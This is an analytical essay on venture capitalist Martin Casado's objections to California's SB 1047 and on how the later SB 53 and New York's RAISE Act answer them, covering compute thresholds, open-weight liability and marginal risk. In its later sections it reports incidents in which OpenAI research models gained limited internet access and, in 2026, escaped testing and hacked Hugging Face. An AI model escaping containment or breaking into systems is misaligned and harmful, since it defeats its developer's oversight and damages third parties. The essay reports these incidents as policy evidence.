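# Martin Casado on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

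## Casado's objections to SB 1047 in 2024

Martin Casado is a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In 2024 he became one of the most prominent opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Two narrower state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, followed in 2025. Casado appears never to have discussed either by name in public, so his case against SB 1047 is the best available basis for judging how far they address his objections.

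Casado came to the SB 1047 debate with a background in computer science. From 1998 to 2003 he worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, running large simulations for the Department of Defense. His doctoral work at Stanford helped start software-defined networking, in which central software, rather than each piece of hardware, decides how a network moves its traffic. He co-founded Nicira in 2007 to build on the idea, and VMware bought the company for $1.26 billion in 2012. In 2016 he joined a16z, which had invested in Nicira. In *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, his colleague Sriram Krishnan introduced him as the leader of much of the firm's AI and infrastructure investing.

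That job gives him a stake in the bill. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, Casado told the podcast host Nathan Labenz that a16z probably had the largest portfolio of AI companies anywhere. He told Krishnan that he personally worked with several private companies planning training runs large enough for the bill to cover, and said his view on that point was biased. He also said that nobody at the firm had told him to campaign. His stake doesn't refute his arguments, but it is a good reason to check them against the text of the bill.

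### What SB 1047 required

The bill concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer trains such a model by running data through it and adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Lawmakers have used the number of arithmetic operations in training as a rough proxy for capability, and a legal cut-off based on that number is called a compute threshold. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, which Casado usually calls "open source." Developers cannot recall published weights, and a law that holds them responsible for their models has to account for this.

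The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the bill's duties itself if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute thresholds.

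Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, crimes on that scale by a model acting with little supervision, or other harms of comparable gravity. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General.

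The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

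The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved the amended version 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

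### Six objections and the replies to them

Most of what Casado himself said is in his interviews with Labenz, around the middle of 2024, and Krishnan, about a week before the Assembly vote. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered many of the same points in a July letter to a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Wiener was usually replying to the firms, not to Casado personally. Casado's objections can be sorted into six groups.

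1. Lawmakers are legislating for imagined future systems. Casado traced the movement behind the bill to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he said he loved, but which in his view describes an ideal AI and no actual machine. His contrast was the early internet. When policymakers debated that, the Morris worm had already taken down real computers, whereas the AI bioweapons under discussion were still theoretical. He also expected AI progress to flatten, as he said every curve in computing eventually does. That forecast has held up badly.

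Wiener told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that people are already trying to cause these harms, and that the question was whether large models would make it easier. This answers half of the objection, since attacks on power grids are real. It doesn't establish the marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to an attacker's existing means, and Casado cares most about that.

2. "AI" has no stable legal definition. Casado told Labenz that the wording in these proposals could take in all non-trivial software, so that a law on AI becomes a law on software in general. The bill's definition was certainly broad. It reached any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and a spam filter arguably does that.

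In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that the definition resembled the one in President Biden's executive order on AI and matched the European Union's. He added that no court would stretch it to cover ordinary software, because the duties applied only above 10^26 operations and $100 million. This seems to be a correct reading of the bill, but it means that only the thresholds kept ordinary software out, and Casado thought they were indefensible.

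3. Model size is a poor measure of danger. With a million dollars and some classified data, Casado told Krishnan, he could probably train something very dangerous, while a $100 million model might be harmless. He went further and suggested that the relationship runs backwards: a large general model averages over its data and so cannot design a novel toxin, but a small one built for the purpose might. He added that compute limits had already failed once, in the late 1990s, and that the industry had caught up with the executive order's 10^26 figure within a year and a half.

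Wiener defended the threshold as a filter. He wrote that models below it had undergone testing for highly hazardous capabilities and, on the evidence then available, could not cause critical harm, so the threshold spared their developers a pointless burden. Casado's example does show that such a filter will miss narrow, dangerous models, and Newsom made nearly the same point in his veto message. But to show that the largest general models are safe, Casado also needed his claim about averaging, which was contested when he made it and looks weaker now.

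4. Duties on developers deter open-weight release. Casado's worry was liability. If Meta could not tell what it might owe when a stranger misused its model, he argued, it would stop publishing weights, and the startups and academics who build on them would lose out. He said Meta had already held models back from the EU for this reason. On principle, he wanted the law to pursue criminals and leave toolmakers alone, as it had with the early security scanners that could also break into computers. He made exceptions for models deliberately trained to do harm, and when Labenz proposed that companies selling autonomous calling agents should make them refuse flagrantly criminal requests, he called that "totally fair."

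Wiener's main reply concerned the shutdown duty, which a16z had attacked as a threat to open source. He was right on this point, since the enrolled bill limits that duty to models the developer controls. But his reply did not fully answer Casado's argument, because the bill also required reasonable care over "covered model derivatives," which included unmodified copies and some copies that other people had altered. In Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier asked how an open-weight developer could give reasonable assurance about a bad actor abroad. Wiener mentioned adversarial testing and referred him to the technical experts. Of the six objections, this one held up best against Wiener's replies.

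5. Compliance costs favor large companies. Casado's standard example was GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which he considered a gift to the social media monopolies because startups could not afford to comply. Nor did he accept that $100 million marks out a giant. A startup that had raised $130 million and spent 80 percent of it on chips would be over the line, he said, and it was unclear whether the figure meant one training run or several. He also feared that a "best practices" standard would let Anthropic, the AI company known for its heavy spending on safety, set the bar for everyone else.

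Wiener answered that only large labs spend that much on a model. He also disputed the idea that big technology companies would capture the regulator, telling Frazier and colleagues that Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would be odd if it served them. The startup in Casado's example would also have had to pass 10^26 operations for the bill to apply, a condition he left out. The bill's text supports his fear about Anthropic better, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered whether its protocol was inferior to those of developers with comparably powerful models.

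6. Rules should start from existing software law. Casado denied being against regulation. Cars, aircraft and medical devices all run on software that the law already governs, he told Labenz, and after years of argument over the internet the conclusion had been to regulate applications and industries and leave the underlying computer science alone. He wanted anyone proposing new rules to fit them into that body of law, and to show first that AI had changed the risks. When Krishnan's co-host, Aarthi Ramamurthy, asked what he would do instead, he proposed funding research into those risks and looking at particular uses: deepfakes, child sexual abuse material, personal data that models might divulge.

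Wiener replied that regulating use and regulating development are compatible. He said that someone who does something terrible with a model should be held responsible, and that if a developer can reasonably design the model to make that less likely, the law should require that too. He added that some of the people who said "regulate the application" were also fighting the bills that would do so. He named no one, and nothing in the two interviews suggests that the charge applies to Casado.

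### State authority, and claims that belong to the firm

Casado did not say in these interviews that states have no business regulating AI. When Krishnan asked him why this was a state effort and not a federal one, he answered by praising Silicon Valley and the California Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill. He had objected earlier to what the state was doing, complaining that California "wants to be the EU" on technology and had pressed on after Washington softened its stance. In the same conversation, he counted California's own statutes among the software laws that already cover AI, and he faulted several of the bill's academic supporters for living outside the state, where they would not suffer its consequences. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted the matter left to the federal government, according to Krishnan's summary of its August letter. Newsom rejected that view in his veto message,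 writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

Andreessen Horowitz made other arguments that cannot be attributed to Casado without evidence. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would weaken the country's position as the global leader in technology. In its introduction to a Q&A with another partner, Anjney Midha, the firm warned that developers could be jailed for perjury if they misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new regulator. Y Combinator went further and said developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this categorically false because perjury means knowingly lying under oath, which does not include honest mistakes or wrong predictions about a model. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty. When Casado summarized the bill for Krishnan, he spoke of liability for catastrophic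 harm where a developer had neglected best practices, and did not mention prison.

Wiener's July letter said the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe followed. But the version of the bill that reached Newsom also let the Attorney General seek penalties for an imminent threat to public safety and court orders to stop a violation.

Casado made errors of his own. He told Krishnan that the bill's backers had kept it "pretty secret" until late in the process, but Wiener had published a detailed outline in September 2023, five months before introducing it, as he reminded critics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). The more serious error concerned the "black box" problem, that researchers cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions. In a 2023 letter to President Biden, a16z asserted that recent advances had "resolved" it. According to *Do experts understand what's going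 on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Lovely's *Lies and deception* reports that Casado later retracted the claim but still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline months afterward. The article, a polemic, calls the claim a lie, but a retraction alone does not establish that it was one.

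The retraction bears on the sixth objection. Labenz had argued that AI is more opaque than ordinary software because developers train these models instead of engineering them, and often do not know what the models will be able to do. Casado replied that nobody had understood the internet either. He did not claim that researchers had worked out how the models function.

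## What Casado has said since the veto

On December 10, 2024, ten weeks after the veto, Casado said at a Fortune conference that he no longer wanted to lead the debate over AI regulation. He was speaking beside Dawn Song, a computer science professor at Berkeley. He said a venture capitalist is clearly biased, and "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation." He admitted that he had been driving it over SB 1047, and he hoped academics and technologists would now inform policymakers instead. Brice (2024) reports in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* that Casado still called SB 1047 the worst of the year's AI bills because it made developers liable. But he did not rule out developer liability. "Maybe it's something worth doing with AI, maybe," he said, adding that it would break with 30 to 40 years of policy.

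Four days later he set out his approach in an essay for Fortune, *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He wrote it himself, so it is a more reliable source for his exact position than the podcasts that followed.

In August 2025, the month before Newsom signed SB 53, Casado recorded a podcast with Anjney Midha, another partner at the firm. The firm's description in *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) says the episode covers Washington's shift from wanting to pause AI to wanting to win a race. getAbstract's summary, also titled *The State of American AI Policy* (2025), blends the two partners' views and misnames the host, so it is weak evidence for what Casado said. According to that summary, they rejected comparisons between open-weight models and nuclear weapons, and praised the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for supporting a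 network of AI evaluators but thought it gave universities too small a part. In the opening lines of a16z's *The Current Reality of American AI Policy* (2025), one speaker wants a "pretty damn good reason" before the country abandons a posture it developed over 40 years. That echoes Casado's remark at the Fortune conference, though the speaker may have been Midha.

His fullest later statement is a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), a podcast of January 20, 2026 with Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy. The governors of California and New York had already signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Casado named only SB 1047 and mentioned neither new law. His exact wording is uncertain because StationLM's transcript is machine-made and its summary credits Ramaswamy with some of Casado's words. He has given interviews since, but the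 one in *A16z's Martin Casado* (Dotan, 2026), published in August 2026, was prompted by the sale of two AI companies, and he was most animated about how investors claim credit for deals.

### From existing law to "regulate use"

Casado made much the same argument in the essay and the January podcast, starting from the premise that AI models are computer systems, which the law already covers. In the essay he wrote that every computer system, present or future, is subject to policies built up over decades, citing the task force on internet crimes against children and the extension of lawful wiretapping to computers. In the podcast he returned to aircraft, whose onboard computers must meet aviation rules. Ramaswamy, a former prosecutor, offered malware as an example, saying that writing it is not a crime, because security testers need the same techniques, but sending it out to compromise other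 people's computers is.

The premise is true but limited. Aviation is an awkward example for someone who opposes duties on developers, because the Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design, including its software, before the aircraft carries passengers. Casado would presumably answer that the duty comes from where the software is deployed. That works for a flight computer, because its maker knows it will be used in an aircraft, but the developer of a general-purpose model knows much less about where the model will be used.

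He then put the burden of proof on anyone who wants new rules. He described existing policy as an equilibrium between innovation and safety, and between what attackers and defenders can do with a technology. He argued that changing it could slow medical research or weaken the country's defenses, so he wanted a much better justification than the thought that AI might be dangerous. He associated that thought with the precautionary principle, the idea that society should restrict an activity that might cause serious harm even without proof that it does. In his view, the principle has been bad for innovation. He called his objection methodological and said he had no ideological leaning either way.

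The essay is less consistent about precaution than this suggests. Casado listed attempts to "regulate math" and to put backdoors in phones and encryption as policies that had failed every time, but he judged that restrictions on chip exports had brought the United States "limited but likely positive outcomes." Export restrictions are precautionary, because they limit who can get powerful hardware before anyone has misused it. His judgment of them also seems inconsistent with his remark to Krishnan a few months earlier that limits on computing power had already failed once.

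Casado believes new rules should rest on a demonstrated marginal risk. Without one, he argued in the podcast, lawmakers can't tell whether a rule addresses the danger, misses it or makes something worse more likely, so they can't weigh its benefit against the harm to innovation. He again cited the internet as a precedent. It brought worms, attacks on critical infrastructure and what he calls asymmetry, meaning that the more a country relies on computers, the more vulnerable it becomes. He said that policymakers studied those dangers and adapted to them, and that the discussion was never about stopping work on the internet.

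Casado cited Song for the claim that nobody yet knows AI's marginal risk. He said that when you ask her what has changed, she answers that this is still a research problem. He found her answer telling because she is a longtime security researcher with some sympathy for the people most worried about AI.

His last point built on his 2024 complaint that "AI" has no stable definition. He said that a rule on development has to describe the system being developed, so it will be full of loopholes, and that lawmakers can only specify uses. This overstates the problem, because a law can set its threshold in arithmetic operations, as SB 1047 did, and those are easy to define. Casado has separate, good reasons to think the number of operations is a poor measure of danger.

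Casado concluded that governments should, for now, regulate the use of AI and leave its development alone. His position depends on the state of the evidence and could change. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) uses the same slogan but bases it on a historical principle, that governments have long regulated how people use technology rather than how companies make it.

Perault asked how the distinction between development and use applies to a company like OpenAI, which both builds models and sells ChatGPT. Casado replied that if someone showed that a method of development was itself damaging, the law should forbid it. Perault suggested FraudGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, as an example, but Casado said that even this would count as use. His own example was a system that its makers could not contain. He said that if someone demonstrated a risk like that, one that today's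 computers do not pose, it would be reasonable to discuss regulating development. He added that nobody had done so, and that there was no point in such rules until someone did.

Casado's answer about FraudGPT makes his position less absolute than the slogan. Building a chatbot for fraud is still software development in the ordinary sense, so he seems to classify cases by purpose, treating the creation of a tool for a crime as "use" and the creation of a general tool as "development". This fits the exception he had already made in 2024 for models deliberately trained to do harm. It leaves open what responsibility a developer has when a general model turns out to be good at something dangerous that nobody trained it to do, which was the main worry behind SB 1047.

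### What would count as proof

Casado uses "marginal risk" in two senses. The essay defines it as a new class of risk that "requires a paradigmatic shift in policy to handle it." A few paragraphs later he writes of the marginal risks of AI "relative to existing computer systems," which is closer to the ordinary meaning, the amount of danger that AI adds. The difference would matter if a model made a known kind of attack ten times easier to carry out. The added danger would be large, but the attack would not belong to a new class, so it might not count under the essay's definition. That definition is also partly circular, because it should help decide whether policy has to change, but a risk qualifies only if policy already has to change.

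Some researchers have measured the added danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from the AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is the kind of research Casado has been asking for, and the result supports him. It is also much better evidence than he offered in the essay. There he pointed out that many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models had been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also pointed out that deepfakes had not swung the 2024 election.

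Still, a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and it tested novices, who are not the only people to worry about. The models it used are well over a year old, and newer ones are far more capable. A null result for one generation of models has to be checked again for the next, so a finding of "no demonstrated marginal risk" soon goes out of date.

An incident at OpenAI has also partly tested Casado's containment example. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that a research model had gained limited internet access and that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

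This does not meet Casado's condition as he stated it. The access was limited, and OpenAI was able to stop and restart the work, so nobody has shown a system that its makers cannot contain. But the incident weakens the case for regulating only the use of AI, because it happened inside the company, with a research model, where a law about what customers do with AI would not have applied.

It is also unclear what would satisfy Casado. He wanted to be shown a risk that does not exist with today's computers, but software that escapes its author's control is an old problem. The Morris worm, his favorite example of a real danger from the early internet, did this. An AI model that evaded its developer's controls could therefore count as a new risk or as a more capable version of an old one, and Casado has not said how to tell which.

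Casado's policy argument no longer depends on his 2024 forecast that AI progress would flatten. In the January podcast, Ramaswamy said that current engineering was not leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area, and asked whether Casado meant the same. Casado answered by returning to marginal risk. He remains unconvinced by discussions that revolve around AGI, according to the introduction to a16z's *Feed Drop from The Generalist*, but his argument now rests only on our ignorance about the risks and the view that ignorance favors leaving the law as it is.

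Many people would draw the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. If nobody knows the marginal risk, it may not be small, and proof may come too late to act on. Newsom accepted a version of this point even as he vetoed SB 1047. Perault put another version to his colleagues, telling them that governments waited for research on social media and that many people think that went badly.

Casado replied that social media is a use of the internet, and that no sensible person wishes we had never created the internet because of it. He allowed that one could say governments had not been aggressive enough. That is fair, but it doesn't answer a complaint about timing. Ramaswamy did answer it, saying that nobody in 1998 could have foreseen what social media would become, so the law has to deal with risks as they emerge. That seems right for harms that a society can notice and then correct, but much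 less reassuring for an engineered pandemic, where the first conclusive evidence might be the disaster itself. Casado's concern about slowing medicine should be weighed against that risk, because precaution can also lead to deaths. How much that matters depends on how burdensome the rule is.

A transparency law is a relatively light rule, and it could help supply the evidence Casado wants. Outsiders can run trials on released models, as Hong and colleagues did, but they can't examine unreleased ones, and they learn of an accident during training only if the company chooses to tell them. Developers hold much of the evidence, so if lawmakers must wait for it before placing duties on them, the wait could be very long.

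At the Fortune conference, Brice reported, Song complained of a "madness about AI regulation" and called the bills rushed. But she had co-written a policy paper recommending greater transparency about how companies design and develop AI, and better monitoring after release. In the January podcast, Casado cited her on the uncertainty but left out these recommendations. He has not said in any of these statements what he thinks of a law that requires little beyond disclosure.

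An incident report records what happened with a model, but marginal risk also depends on what would have happened without it. Learning that still requires a controlled comparison, so disclosure alone would not settle the matter.

### Startups, uncertainty and Chinese models

Casado's case for waiting is much stronger if even light rules do serious damage. His evidence of damage comes mostly from his own work as an investor. He said in the January podcast that in the previous two weeks a venture investor who was very keen on AI had withdrawn a term sheet, which sets out a proposed investment, because of uncertainty about regulation. He thought this would probably kill the startup. He also said that engineers he tries to recruit ask about regulation all the time, and that the uncertainty makes it harder for startups to win customers.

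He did not name the investor or the startup, or say which law or bill had worried them. The story may well be accurate, but one withdrawn offer is weak evidence of how often this happens, and Casado has an interest in the conclusion.

The regulatory uncertainty is real. Song counted 120 federal AI proposals in 2024 and 600 more across 45 states, and by January 2026 Ramaswamy put the state total at 1,200. But Casado said explicitly that uncertainty did more harm than any given rule, which is an odd reason to keep waiting. Pending bills can frighten investors for years without passing, whereas founders would at least know whether a settled law with a clear threshold applied to them. Casado would instead wait until researchers have established the marginal risk, and he gave no date for that.

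He made a similar argument about open-weight models. The United States has the best AI by far, he said, but its leading models are proprietary, and China is ahead in the open ones that hobbyists, academics and startups build on. He estimated that about 80 percent of the startups that pitch to him and use an open model use a Chinese one. He saw a commercial danger that a Chinese developer could keep its largest model to itself for six months before releasing it, putting every American startup that depended on its models six months behind. He added that some very knowledgeable people had opposed open release in America for fear of helping China, and that China had pulled ahead anyway.

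The 80 percent figure is one investor's impression from his meetings, and it leaves out startups that use proprietary models. Even if it is exactly right, it doesn't explain why American labs publish so few strong open models, because it only describes what founders choose.

On that question Casado was more careful than the firm was in its headline message. He said it would be incorrect to reduce the problem to regulation. He explained that a country in second place would be expected to give its technology away, while the leader keeps its own proprietary. He also blamed copyright suits. American labs seem to train their open models on synthetic data, meaning data that other models generated, and he guessed they do this to stop people from extracting copyrighted images and suing. An AI safety law would affect neither cause. But he then said it was "very, very clear" that regulatory uncertainty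 was keeping American companies from releasing strong open models, which is more than his evidence supports.

Since then at least one large American company has released such a model. Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo on December 1, 2026, more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reported that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 percent for Anthropic's proprietary Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, which fits what Casado said about China. Whatever uncertainty remained did not keep Amazon from publishing, but Amazon can afford more legal help than smaller developers can, so its decision is weak evidence of how the uncertainty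 affects them.

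## SB 53 measured against his objections

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that any California law on frontier models "must be based on empirical evidence and science." He then commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to provide that basis. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

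The group published its final report in June 2025, and part of it resembles Casado's argument. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), quotes the group urging policymakers to "center their calculus around the marginal risk" and ask whether AI models pose dangers beyond those of older technologies such as search engines. But the group did not conclude that lawmakers should wait. It reasoned that developers know the most about their models' risks and compared them to the tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. It therefore recommended disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Transformer judged that these ideas mostly matched what Newsom had vetoed, except that the group barely discussed liability.

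Wiener already had a smaller bill before the Legislature. In July he rewrote it around the group's recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The expansion seems to have lost him some support. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate passed the earlier version 37–0 in May but agreed to the final one 29–8 on September 13, the day after the Assembly passed it 59–7. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).

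### What the law requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers," meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

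A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The state does not prescribe what the framework must promise, but a large developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law.

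Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

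The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments that narrowed this group. "Illusion" is a bit strong, because other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53. But legislators removed contractors from the new protections, and outside testers are often contractors.

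SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. That part takes effect only if the Legislature funds it, and even then the first step is a report on how to build the cluster.

SB 53 omits most of what made SB 1047 contentious. It does not require developers to build a shutdown capability or hire auditors, and it does not forbid them to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It creates no state board to oversee them and does not require cloud companies to check whether their customers are training a frontier model. The bill was stricter in July, when it called for audits from 2030, set penalties of up to $10 million and counted a developer with $100 million in revenue as large. Legislators dropped these provisions in the last weeks before the vote, after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats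 New York's to Finish Line*.

### Startups and open-weight models

SB 53 mostly meets Casado's fifth objection, that compliance costs favor large companies. For example, a startup with $5 million in revenue might fine-tune an open-weight model. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, which implies a price of roughly $1 per 10^18 operations. At that price, the startup could spend all its revenue on computing and reach only 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of SB 53's threshold. The original developer's operations do not count toward the startup's total, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power a company has used itself. SB 1047, by contrast, put duties on some companies that fine-tuned other people's models.

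A laboratory with $600 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations has to comply with all of SB 53. The startup in Casado's 2024 example, which spent $104 million on chips, would have to comply with only part of it. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, that sum buys 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

| | Startup fine-tuning an open model | Casado's 2024 startup | Laboratory |
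|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $5 million revenue | $104 million spent on chips, revenue under $500 million | $600 million revenue |
| Operations | 5 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Transparency report | No | Seven basic facts | Basic facts and risk assessments |
| Incident reports | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | None | $1 million per violation |

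The seven facts include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a startup could write them up in an afternoon. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.17 percent of the laboratory's annual revenue.

Some evidence supports Casado's comparison with GDPR. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, by his colleagues Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), cites a study which found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after that law, compared with less than 5 percent for large ones. But unlike GDPR, SB 53 exempts nearly all small companies.

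His fear that Anthropic would set the bar for everyone else also has some merit. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and told the committee in a letter that the requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already do. It argued that without the law, competition would tempt laboratories to cut back on safety and disclosure. A skeptic could see an established company writing its own practices into law. Still, each company chooses what its framework promises, and the rivals bound by the law, such as Google and Meta, can easily afford to write one. The greater danger may be that the law sets too low a bar, because punishing companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to keep those promises vague.

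SB 53 also largely meets the fourth objection, that duties on developers deter open-weight release. The law does not make a developer liable for what strangers do with its model, and it drops SB 1047's duty of reasonable care over copies and derivatives. Its security provisions concern unreleased weights, so they do not prevent a developer from publishing them.

Two smaller worries remain. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked legislators to state that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model, but the final law does not say so. Transformer noted that courts could use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care in an ordinary lawsuit. Casado's concern about unpredictable liability therefore still applies, though less strongly, but that liability comes from general law that applied to Meta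 before SB 53.

### Vague definitions and imagined harms

SB 53 largely resolves Casado's second objection, that "AI" has no stable legal definition. It keeps the broad wording of SB 1047 but applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A spam filter would not qualify, however much computing power went into it. Terms like "broad" leave room for argument, but hardly anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations will be unsure whether it is general.

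His first objection, that lawmakers were legislating for imagined future systems, is weaker now than when Newsom signed the law, because he can no longer say that the harm is only imagined. By August 2026, OpenAI's own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This is closer than September's incident at OpenAI to the Morris worm, Casado's example of a real danger, because the models broke into another company's systems. The hack was not a catastrophe, and it is not evidence that AI bioweapons are likely. Casado could also reply that hacking is an old danger.

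SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Wiener called that a mistake, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The gap appears to come from the statute's definitions, which count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody qualifies only if the damage is catastrophic in scale, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. According to the committee's analysis, one of the late concessions to opponents was to limit some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

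This is a serious weakness in a law meant to produce evidence, because near misses are often the most useful incidents for judging AI's risks, and developers can keep many of them private. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, responded to the hack by asking California to amend it to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

There is little other evidence from the law's first year. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary of incident reports until January 1, 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence when acting early and acting late are both risky. It also says California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Dawn Song, whom Casado cites on the uncertainty about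 marginal risk, sat on the report's advisory group, although this does not mean she agrees with all of it.

### The 10^26 threshold

SB 53 does not resolve Casado's third objection, that model size is a poor measure of danger. Newsom made much the same complaint about SB 1047 but later signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage. SB 53 counts those operations too, so most of the year's Claude models appear to fall outside its definition of a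 frontier model. The law does not require Anthropic to publish transparency reports for them or to report incidents involving them, though it can do so voluntarily. Under the whistleblower rules, however, if Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, its safety staff can report catastrophic dangers from its smaller models as well.

This is good evidence for Casado's general claim, but it fits his reasoning less well. In 2024 he complained that the industry had quickly caught up with 10^26, which suggests that the threshold would soon cover too many models. At Anthropic it has covered too few, because better methods let the company build frontier models with less computing. Kaplan's statement also doesn't support Casado's suggestion that small specialized models may be more dangerous than large general ones. If anything, it supports a lower threshold, or one based on what models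 can do, and either would bring more developers under the law.

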